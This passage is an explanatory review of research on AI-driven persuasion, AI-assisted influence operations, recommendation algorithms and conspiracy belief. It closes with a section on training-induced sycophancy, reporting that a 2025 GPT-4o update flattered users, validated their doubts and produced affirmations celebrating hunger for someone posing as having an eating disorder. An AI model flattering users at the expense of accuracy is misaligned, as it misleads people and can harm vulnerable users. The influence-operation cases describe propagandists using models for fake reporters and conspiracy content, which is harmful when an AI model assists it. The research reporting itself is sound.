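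Newer models have since persuaded people more effectively than campaign videos in experiments. That would lower the cost of persuading each person, but it wouldn't make anyone more willing to start a conversation. Campaigns may find better ways to start one. They already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that some now use AI to continue the conversation when a voter replies.

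### Whether the fears are overblown

The best-known sceptical argument predates most of this evidence. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that making misinformation cheaper to produce with AI would have little effect, because false stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user consumed very little of them. A small group of people consumed most of them, and this group differed from other users in its desire for such stories rather than its access to them. Conspiracy theories, for example, are easy to find online in every country but more popular in corrupt ones.

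Simon, Altay and Mercier made similar arguments about quality and personalisation. People had long been able to make convincing fake images with Photoshop, but many propagandists preferred real photographs with false captions because these worked well enough. Since most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news for misinformation to outweigh reliable news. Tailoring a message to a reader also does not make it cheaper to reach them.

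In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Simon and Altay updated the argument after a year in which countries with nearly half the world's population held elections. They concluded that AI had mattered much less than politicians' willingness to lie. They also cited research showing that campaigns achieve little even with huge budgets. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on people's choice of candidate in American general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact.

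Later evidence supports much of this. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, still expect that most people will consume little political news and that public opinion will be hard to change durably at scale. They think AI will matter more by making surveillance and content production easier for groups with few resources, and by letting governments build their preferred narratives into AI systems.

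The amount of AI-made political content has grown. According to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from China's state news agency, Xinhua, the Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million before the November elections, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. These figures measure campaign spending and don't show how many votes the ads won. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which reports on a meeting of researchers held days before the vote, still lists AI's effectiveness among the open questions.

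Other parts of the sceptical case now look weaker. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier described the possibility that chatbots would form relationships with people and then mislead them as "entirely speculative" and set it aside. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week. In 2025 Simon and Altay suggested that AI might be more persuasive when the evidence was on its side, but the 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories found that AI could promote the theories about as effectively as it refuted them.

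People probably also get more political information from AI than they used to. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news. Xinhua reports a 2026 survey of American voters in which one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't measure the increase precisely.

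The argument from demand applies mainly to content that people have to seek out. Few people want to read propaganda, but nearly everyone asks ordinary questions, and an assistant that mixes a false claim into an answer about a candidate or a vaccine can reach people who weren't looking for misinformation.

### What influence operations have achieved

AI companies regularly report on groups they catch using their models for influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations run by governments, state media, private firms and others. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two more from China, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a fake think tank that claimed famous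 academics as its experts and copied most of its articles from elsewhere.

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays on a single platform without spreading, to Category Six.

| Operation | What it produced | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on some 70 fake news sites | Little engagement from real people | Two |
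| Turkish company targeting Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site | No sign of spread to real communities | Two |
| Chinese operators attacking US tariffs and technology policy | Batches of short comments, and cartoons | Little or no engagement | One |
| Russian operators promoting the fake think tank | Posts and comments on five platforms | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three |
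| Russian operators at a radio station in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcast material | Radio listeners, Telegram users and readers of local news outlets | Four |

The volume of content had little to do with the size of the audience. The French agency produced thousands of articles, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite political slants for different readers, and hardly anyone responded. The Russians in the Central African Republic reached far more people because they had a radio station. Anthropic found that, across its cases, the operations with the widest genuine reach distributed their material through state media. AI helped write the scripts, but the station already had listeners, much as Simon, Altay and Mercier would have predicted. They had also warned that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more damage elsewhere.

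An operation without its own audience can try to reach readers through existing news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write under their names. They tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them.

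Most of what these operations wrote was slanted news and commentary, but some of it promoted conspiracy theories. The Chinese operators asked ChatGPT for comments with antisemitic themes such as "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion", and for a post alleging that American intelligence agencies had hacked mobile networks. The Turkish company's system produced fake intelligence dossiers with invented allegations against a Malaysian opposition politician and civil society groups.

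None of these reports measures whether anyone changed their beliefs. The Breakout Scale rates how far content spreads, but content that reaches a huge audience may not argue for anything. PBS's *AI content supercharges confusion and spreads misleading information, critics warn* mentions fake videos of cats competing in Olympic diving and rabbits on a trampoline, each with hundreds of millions of views. To find out whether an influence operation worked, researchers would need to compare the beliefs of similar people who did and didn't see its content.

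The companies' cases may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic often catches operations while they are still being built, too early to have found an audience, and it cannot track content once it leaves Claude. A successful operation might use several companies' models or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company would see it. OpenAI says that Chinese operators' own strategy emphasises such models. The reports therefore show that many AI-assisted operations fail, but not that nearly all do.

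### Coordinated AI accounts

Most of these operations used AI to help people do familiar work faster. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of more autonomous operations, in which groups of AI agents imitate human social behaviour and adjust to the people around them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks to African countries, builds on their work and defines a swarm more strictly. The agents must keep partly stable identities or roles, share information, adapt to how people respond, and pursue a common goal with some independence from their operators. This definition excludes a network of accounts that repeats prepared messages, as well as a person who uses a chatbot to write posts for fifty fake accounts.

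By this definition, the thousand accounts aimed at Malaysia were probably not a swarm. The software made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and operators could set how many artificial views a politician's posts should receive. But Anthropic does not describe the accounts choosing their own arguments or learning from readers' replies.

A real swarm could avoid the problem Chen and colleagues had with their advertisements, because its accounts could join discussions people were already having instead of inviting them to a new one. Chen and colleagues say that flooding social media might be cheaper than recruiting people to talk with a chatbot. A swarm could also create a false impression of agreement. Someone who would ignore one stranger's claim about a rigged election might take it more seriously after twenty apparently unconnected neighbours repeated it.

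These are reasons to expect a swarm to be more effective than one chatbot, but they don't measure its effect. Schroeder and colleagues describe an emerging threat whose eventual impact is "not predetermined". Platforms can limit a swarm by checking who is behind an account, though the checks would have to keep up with agents that imitate people well.

### Labels that disclose AI authorship

Labelling arguments as AI-written may not protect people from being persuaded by them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, using AI-written messages about policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed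 it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

The same seems to be true of conversations. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot introduce itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human. The estimated difference in the chatbot's immediate effect on the two groups was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, and there was still no significant difference five weeks later.

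Those experiments tested arguments about policy, and a reader who finds an argument convincing has little reason to drop it because a machine wrote it. Labels also failed to help with false factual claims, even though knowing the source of such a claim could be a good reason to doubt it. In *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, two experiments with 1,223 people in total, a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought its author was a human or an AI. Warning people beforehand about AI as a source lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A disclaimer had no effect. Correcting the misinformation afterwards reduced its influence, but only the warning and the correction together eliminated it.

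Labels may still be worth having, because people have an interest in knowing who or what is addressing them. But they have done very little to protect people from persuasion, even those who noticed and believed them. Outside an experiment, many people wouldn't see a label. The propagandists Anthropic described had no reason to add one, and they asked Claude to remove signs that a machine had written their text. Readers couldn't easily check for themselves either. When Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

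### Replies to the sceptics

The effect of one conversation may fade, but repeated conversations could sustain it. In an earlier experiment, between 36% and 42% of an AI's effect remained after a month. If the same were true of a conversation that moved someone 12.9 points, about 5 points would remain a month later. If the person then had a new conversation each month, and each one only restored the original effect, they would stay between about 5 and 13 points from where they started for as long as the conversations continued. Nobody has tested this, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list it among the questions for future research.

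Advertisements can't respond to objections, and most voters have no particular reason to trust them, which limits what the sceptics can conclude from the 754 advertisements that achieved almost nothing in eight months. Trust seems to matter a great deal to whether repetition persuades. *Don't Panic Yet* describes research in which repeated exposure to Donald Trump's false statements increased belief in them among Republicans and decreased it among Democrats. People who consult an assistant every day are likely to trust it as Republicans trust Trump. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators exploited trust more crudely by cloning a real activist's account and using it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran.

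A second reply is that a few AI assistants already reach more people than any propagandist could recruit. Just before the 2026 midterms, someone released a video falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims. The people behind the video only needed to get a false story into the material that the companies' models drew on, which they could do without controlling the models.

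However, an assistant with many users may still have few conversations about any one claim. If half the population uses an assistant but only 2% of those users ask it about a particular theory, then 1% of the population has the conversation. The average shift is then 0.13 points, the same as for the campaign that had to recruit people. To get anywhere near 6.45 points, the assistant would have to raise the subject itself with millions of people, some of whom would presumably notice and complain.

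The same reach can work against conspiracy theories. In the Brennan Center's tests, chatbots consistently disputed false claims about elections, such as rigged voting machines. Whether a dominant assistant spreads or weakens a theory therefore depends largely on the company that trains it and on any government that can pressure that company. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that a developer could tilt a contest between two campaigns by deciding which positions its model will argue for, even if both had equal access to it.

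An effect too small to show up in a poll could still decide a close election. Suppose 10 million people vote, and a campaign gets 100,000 of them to talk with its chatbot. If 5% of those 100,000 switched from the rival candidate, the campaign would gain 5,000 votes and its rival would lose 5,000, enough to overturn a loss of fewer than 10,000 votes. The 5% matches the 5-point rise in support for the tuition policy that remained a month after people talked with Claude. At the $2.64 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid with their second advertisement, the 100,000 conversations would cost $264,000.

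This calculation is optimistic for the campaign. People hold on to a preferred candidate much more firmly than to an opinion about college tuition, as the average effect of zero in those 40 field experiments suggests. The rival could also buy 100,000 conversations of its own, and the two efforts might largely cancel out. The first campaign or foreign government to use such a chatbot would have less competition, at least for one election.

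## Recommendation algorithms and the spread of conspiracy beliefs

Before people blamed chatbots for spreading conspiracy theories, they blamed recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or groups that a platform shows each user. This accusation was made in the late 2010s. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) cites a poll in which about 77% of Americans blamed social media and the internet for a rise in conspiracy belief.

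The accusation combines three claims: that the algorithms recommended conspiracy theories, that people saw more of these theories as a result, and that people came to believe them. There is good evidence that the algorithms recommended conspiracy theories, at least until 2019. The evidence that they increased how many people saw is mixed and varies by platform. There is very little evidence that they made people believe the theories, partly because few researchers have measured this directly.

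### How engagement ranking works

A large platform has far more material than anyone could look through. Its software first narrows this down to a manageable set of candidates for each user, such as videos from channels they follow or videos that people with similar histories have watched. A statistical model trained on past behaviour then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. The software combines the predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring items first. Real systems predict many responses, including likes, shares and comments, but a simple score for a video could be

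score = chance of a click × minutes watched after a click.

Suppose someone has just finished a documentary about the Apollo missions. The model predicts a 4% chance that they will click on a geology lecture and five minutes of viewing if they do, which multiply to a score of 0.2. For a video claiming that NASA faked the landings, it predicts a 6% chance and ten minutes, for a score of 0.6. The formula doesn't account for whether a video is true, so the hoax video ranks first even though nobody at the company wanted to promote it.

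If the user watches the hoax video, the model raises its predictions for similar videos, for this user and for others with similar histories. Past recommendations therefore influence future ones. People who make videos may also notice which ones the platform recommends and make more like them.

An algorithm that maximises viewing time favours conspiracy theories only if they hold people's attention unusually well. *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) argues that they do, because they are novel and provocative, and notes that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg has said extreme content increases engagement. YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, denied that this was true of YouTube, and the company said its algorithm did not consider only viewing time. Even if Mohan was right about the average user, the algorithm could favour conspiracy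 theories for people who had already watched a few.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways recommendation algorithms could go wrong. In a "filter bubble", users keep getting more of what they already watch, while in a "rabbit hole" the recommendations also become more extreme over time. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci popularised the rabbit hole idea in 2018, when she argued that YouTube's algorithm seemed to "constantly up the stakes". A filter bubble could keep a believer supplied with conspiracy theories, but of the two, only a rabbit hole would explain how someone with no interest in them became a believer.

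### What YouTube and Facebook recommended

Faddoul and colleagues measured how often YouTube recommended conspiracy videos. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and collected the 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching next. They then used a program to estimate how likely each video was to promote a conspiracy theory, based on its title, description, transcript and comments. A human judged about 78% of the videos the program flagged to be conspiratorial, and the program flagged 86% of the videos the human judged conspiratorial. The researchers adjusted their estimates for false alarms but not for the conspiratorial videos the program missed.

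At the peak in late 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations were for conspiracy videos, or about 6% when recommendations beside popular videos were given more weight. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those claiming that the earth is flat. The unweighted share fell to 3% by early June. The weighted share then rose again, and at the end of the study it was only 40% below its level at the time of the announcement.

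YouTube reported larger reductions, of 50% in June 2019 and 70% in December. But its figures were for the time people spent watching such videos after a recommendation, so they don't contradict an audit that counted recommendations.

The reduction was also uneven. Ten channels went from supplying over 20% of the conspiracy recommendations to less than 0.5% after the change. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5% to 25%, mostly by mixing ordinary videos with conspiratorial ones. The researchers found hardly any recommendations for the subjects that YouTube had named in its announcement. They found none for conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus, although plenty of those videos were on the site, so YouTube could evidently keep a subject out of its recommendations when it chose to.

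These figures cover more than conspiracy theories in the usual sense. The largest group of videos was about alternative science and history, including claims that aliens built the pyramids, and another was about religious prophecies. QAnon, the "deep state" and similar political theories made up about an eighth of the recommendations the program flagged. However, the audit used no personal viewing history, so someone who regularly watched conspiracy videos would probably have received more of them.

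Facebook's own researchers ran a smaller test in 2019. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Fed Its Own Researchers QAnon Garbage* reports that they created an account for a fictitious conservative woman named Carol Smith, who was interested in politics, parenting and Christianity. VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* reports that the test accounts followed a few well-known pages, such as Fox News and Donald Trump. Within a day, Facebook was recommending polarising pages, and within two days it was steering Carol towards QAnon. The researchers described a "barrage of extreme, conspiratorial, and graphic content". Their report became public in 2021 as part of a release of thousands of pages. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* explains that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had disclosed these pages to American regulators and Congress.

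A test with so few accounts can't establish how many real users had the same experience. But millions of Americans shared Carol's interests, and finding QAnon didn't require searching for it.

QAnon started in 2017 with anonymous posts on the message board 4chan. In August 2020, NBC News reported that an internal Facebook investigation had found thousands of QAnon groups and pages with millions of members and followers, though one person could belong to many of them. Facebook banned such groups and pages that October. Snopes' *QAnon Still Thrives on Facebook Nearly a Year After 'Ban'* (2021) easily found posts that combined QAnon slogans with hashtags about saving children. By then, the movement had members who could find each other without Facebook's recommendations.

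### Whether recommendations increased what people saw

In 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal Facebook presentation from 2016, which attributed 64% of all extremist group joins to the company's recommendation tools. Some of these people might have joined anyway, so the figure doesn't prove that the tools were responsible for most of the joining.

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) illustrates the problem with a shopping example. Someone visits Amazon to buy winter gloves, sees a recommended hat and clicks on it. If they needed a hat, they might have searched for one anyway, in which case the recommendation didn't cause the visit to the hat's page. Similarly, if 64 of every 100 people who joined extremist groups had clicked on a recommendation, and half of those would have found the group anyway, the tools caused 32 of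 the joins. The true share is unknown but was probably substantial, since people can't search for a group or movement they have never heard of.

The best early evidence that YouTube leads users to increasingly extreme content came from comments. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 72 million comments on 349 channels and found that users consistently moved from milder to more extreme channels, with many commenters on far-right "alt-right" videos having earlier commented on less extreme ones. But people whose views were hardening for other reasons would show the same pattern. When the researchers examined over two million recommendations from mid-2019, they could reach alt-right material only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations.

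Browsing records allow a more direct test because they include what people watched and the pages they visited just before. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) covers 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, a period that includes the peak in conspiracy recommendations. Far-right videos, a category that included QAnon material, rose from 0.17% to 0.30% of all viewing time, but the number of people who mainly watched them did not grow. If recommendations had been leading people towards extremes, far-right videos should have become more common late in long viewing sessions, but they did not.

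Only 36% of views of far-right videos came directly after another YouTube video, and 41% came from an outside website. The researchers conclude that viewers were mostly following their own tastes. However, another 8% of views came from YouTube's homepage, which also shows recommendations, so the algorithm could have been responsible for up to about 44%. The records did not include which videos YouTube had recommended.

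For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record both what YouTube recommended to 1,181 Americans and what they watched in the second half of 2020. Only 6% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. About 85% of views of extremist channels came from people who subscribed to at least one. Viewers of these channels also tended to have scored high on hostility towards women in a survey two years earlier.

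The researchers then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time. They included both extremist channels and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

| Condition added | Share of video views | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
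| The person did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Very few views met all the conditions, but 3% of American adults would be nearly eight million people with at least one such view in a few months. The last two conditions may also exclude too many views. Someone who discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2018 and subscribed would count in 2020 as having sought it out. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that the people most open to such material may already have been radicalised before YouTube's 2019 changes.

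Neither set of browsing records isolates the effect of the algorithm, because nobody can observe what the same person would have watched without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, approximated this with automated accounts. Four accounts each watched the same 60 videos that a real person had watched in 2021 or 2022. One account continued with the person's next 60 videos. The others instead followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, for example always playing the top suggestion. The researchers then calculated

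effect of the person's own preferences = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following account watched.

On average, people chose more partisan videos than they would have seen by following the recommendations, and the difference was larger for those who watched a lot of far-right content. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

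This is strong evidence against a YouTube rabbit hole in 2021 and 2022, but much weaker evidence about 2018, when the algorithm was different. The study also takes each person's first 60 videos as given, although earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes behind them.

Most of this research classified channels by their politics, so it tracks conspiracy theories only roughly and might miss a viewer devoted to flat-earth videos. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* tested recommendations about vaccines, a subject of many conspiracy theories. Starting from a World Health Organization video about vaccines, the researchers found very few recommendations of anti-vaccine videos. The suggestions usually drifted towards pro-vaccine or unrelated material.

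### Whether recommendations changed beliefs

The largest experiments on beliefs took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in a collaboration between academics and the platforms' owner, Meta. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues changed the feeds of some of their 23,377 participants for three months. Content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics fell to 36% of what these participants saw, compared with 54% in the control group. They also saw less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. The changes did not measurably affect eight political attitudes, including belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them.

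*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) reports another of the Meta experiments, which replaced the algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms but saw more untrustworthy content. The change did not detectably affect their political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes a third experiment that reduced the number of reshared posts and again found no effect on polarised opinions.

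Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube to test whether slanted recommendations change people's opinions. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people, using real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants chose what to watch from four suggestions at a time. Some got two suggestions on each side of the issue, while others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched, but mostly had no detectable effect on their opinions. The two exceptions were shifts of 3 and 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. In the fourth experiment, some people watched a series of increasingly extreme videos, which also had little effect.

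People watched for 23 minutes on average, so the experiments can't exclude a gradual change over months. The researchers also avoided subjects such as vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons. Americans have heard the arguments about guns and wages many times, but everything in a person's first video about QAnon might be new to them.

An experiment on X did find an effect on political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The algorithm strongly favoured engaging posts, and those it showed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. It also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists.

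People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations overall (interval 0.04 to 0.21). The experiment did not measure belief in conspiracy theories directly. The closest outcome was opinion of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. About 25% of those who switched called the investigations unacceptable, for example because they saw them as an attempt to stop his campaign, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

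Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm having led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. This could explain why the Meta experiments found no effect from turning the algorithm off, since most participants had presumably been using it for years. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who keep the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not rule out differences in personality.

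Other researchers have altered X's feed without the company's help. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to raise or lower the ranking of posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democracy. After ten days, this had changed how warmly participants felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* had similarly found that users felt worse about their political opponents immediately after reading posts selected by the platform's algorithm. Feed ranking can therefore change political feelings and opinions, which makes an effect on conspiracy belief plausible, though nobody has demonstrated one.

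### Why the methods disagree

These results conflict less than they seem to, because each method measures something different. Audits with automated accounts show what a platform recommends, browsing records show which recommendations people follow, and field experiments measure the average effect of altering the feed.

Imagine a platform on which 10% of the recommendations beside news videos lead to conspiracy theories. Most users ignore them, but 1% watch them for hours. Half of those would have found such videos elsewhere, so the algorithm has drawn in the other half, or one user in every 200. Accurate studies of this platform would reach different conclusions. An audit would find that it heavily promotes conspiracy theories. Browsing records would show a tiny, dedicated audience that often arrives from other websites. A field experiment would probably detect no effect.

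Field experiments are especially likely to miss effects on a few people. If 1% of the participants in the Facebook experiment had moved by three standard deviations and nobody else had moved, the average would have shifted by only 0.03 standard deviations, well below what the researchers could detect. An experiment also changes only its participants' feeds, so if an algorithm encourages thousands of people to produce conspiracy videos, those videos remain available to both the treatment and control groups.

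Automated accounts, by contrast, can record alarming recommendations that few people would follow. They also may not receive the same recommendations as people do. In the vaccine study, real users who searched for anti-vaccine content got more pro-vaccine suggestions than automated methods had indicated. The accounts' own activity can also change the recommendations being measured. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit of X, had each account browse both the algorithmic and the chronological feed, and warns that activity on one could affect what appeared on the other.

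Timing also explains some of the disagreement. The most worrying recommendations date from 2018 and 2019, but most of the careful studies of viewing and belief came after YouTube changed its algorithm, and outsiders can't rerun the old version.

### Whether conspiracy belief has risen

If recommendation algorithms had converted people on a large scale, more people should now believe conspiracy theories. Uscinski and colleagues looked for such a rise by repeating poll questions that Americans had been asked about 37 conspiracy theories between 1966 and 2020. Six of the theories had gained believers, 15 had lost them and 16 showed no significant change.

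| Belief | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities are hiding contact with aliens | 23% (2019) | 33% (2020) |
| George Soros is secretly plotting to control the world | 19% (2011) | 26% (2021) |
| The government faked the moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% (2021) |
| US officials planned the 9/11 attacks | 19% (2011) | 19% (2021) |
| Police conspired to frame O.J. Simpson | 34% (1995) | 11% (2021) |
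| Reagan's campaign made a deal with Iran to delay the release of American hostages | 43% (1991) | 12% (2021) |

Several of the steepest falls involved scandals that had faded from the news. The 30 beliefs outside the seven largest falls barely changed on average, so "stable" describes the trend better than "declining". Polls in six European countries in 2016 and 2018 had similar results, with one significant increase and seven decreases in 35 comparisons. Americans' general tendency to see secret plots behind events did not rise between 2012 and 2021 either.

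Heavy users of some platforms hold more conspiracy beliefs. In a survey that *YouNICon* (2023) cites, this link was stronger for 4chan and the related site 8kun than for Reddit, Twitter or YouTube. 4chan orders its discussions mainly by how recently someone replied, without predicting what each visitor will like. Its users' beliefs are therefore probably shaped more by who goes there and what they say to each other than by any recommendation algorithm.

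Belief in QAnon, the hardest case for this reassuring account, barely changed while journalists were describing explosive growth. The share of Americans who called themselves believers was 5% in August 2019 and 6% in May 2021, a difference that could be due to chance. Many more accepted related ideas. About a third agreed that elites in government and Hollywood were running a child sex trafficking ring, which helps explain why 17% endorsed QAnon's central claims in the poll that Cassam cites. Facebook's groups may therefore mostly have gathered people who already believed.

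Uscinski and colleagues infer that conspiracy theories online mainly reinforce views that people already hold. The idea of a secret, evil elite is much older than QAnon, but QAnon did not exist before 2017. By 2019, when the researchers first asked about it, about 5% of American adults believed in it. YouTube's conspiracy recommendations peaked during those two years, and Carol Smith's account received its QAnon suggestions at the end of them. The stable level of belief after 2019 therefore doesn't show how much the algorithms contributed to that initial growth.

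## What the history of recommendation algorithms implies for AI chatbots

People who expect chatbots to spread conspiracy theories often cite social media as a precedent. Their argument has four premises:

1. Recommendation algorithms spread belief in conspiracy theories.
2. They did so because companies optimised them for engagement rather than truth.
3. Chatbots are under similar commercial pressure.
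4. A conversation changes beliefs more than a feed does.

If all four premises are true, chatbots should spread conspiracy beliefs even more than feeds did. The first premise is poorly supported. There is good evidence that YouTube and Facebook recommended conspiracy theories, but very little that their recommendations made people believe them. The other three premises still matter, because chatbots could spread false beliefs even if feeds never did.

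### Engagement and predictable users

YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos after it changed its algorithm in 2019, so the algorithm's design mattered. The drop doesn't prove that optimising for engagement had favoured those videos, though it would have done so if they held some people's attention unusually well.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell suspects that algorithms rewarded for clicks learn to make people's political views more extreme, without anyone having intended it. In a passage reproduced in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, he argues that such an algorithm can get more clicks by changing its users than by giving them what they already like. Predictable users are easier to supply with things they will click on, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

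Whether this would happen depends on how far ahead the algorithm's reward looks. Suppose a moderate clicks on 10% of the political articles they see, and a committed partisan clicks on 20% of articles from their own side. Over a year, 1,000 articles would get 100 clicks from the moderate. An algorithm could instead show the moderate slanted articles from the start. If they clicked on only 5% of the first 200 but had become a partisan by then, the total would be

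(200 × 5%) + (800 × 20%) = 170 clicks.

An algorithm rewarded for the year's total could learn to do this, but one that only predicts the next click would avoid the slanted articles because they get fewer clicks at first. It might still make someone more partisan by accident, if they clicked on a slanted article and the algorithm then showed them more.

Researchers have reproduced this kind of manipulation in simulations with artificial users. The evidence from real platforms is much weaker. X's algorithm did shift some users' political opinions, but the experiment did not test whether the algorithm had learned to do so because this made them more predictable. On YouTube, automated accounts that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than real people chose for themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the algorithm pushing people towards extremes. Russell's argument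 also doesn't explain why the algorithm would steer people towards politics in particular, since someone who watches football every evening is very predictable too.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It can result from ordinary training, even if the chatbot doesn't plan a year ahead. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company has a model write several responses to a prompt and scores them with "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

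A user might ask a chatbot what it thinks of his theory that NASA faked the moon landings. The chatbot could correct him or praise his insight. Which reply scores higher depends on how much weight the company gives to accuracy and to user approval.

| Reply | Accuracy | User approval | Score with 80% weight on accuracy | Score with 40% weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects him | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
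| Praises his insight | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

With less weight on accuracy, training would reward praise for a false theory, although nobody at the company had decided to promote it.

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

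Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

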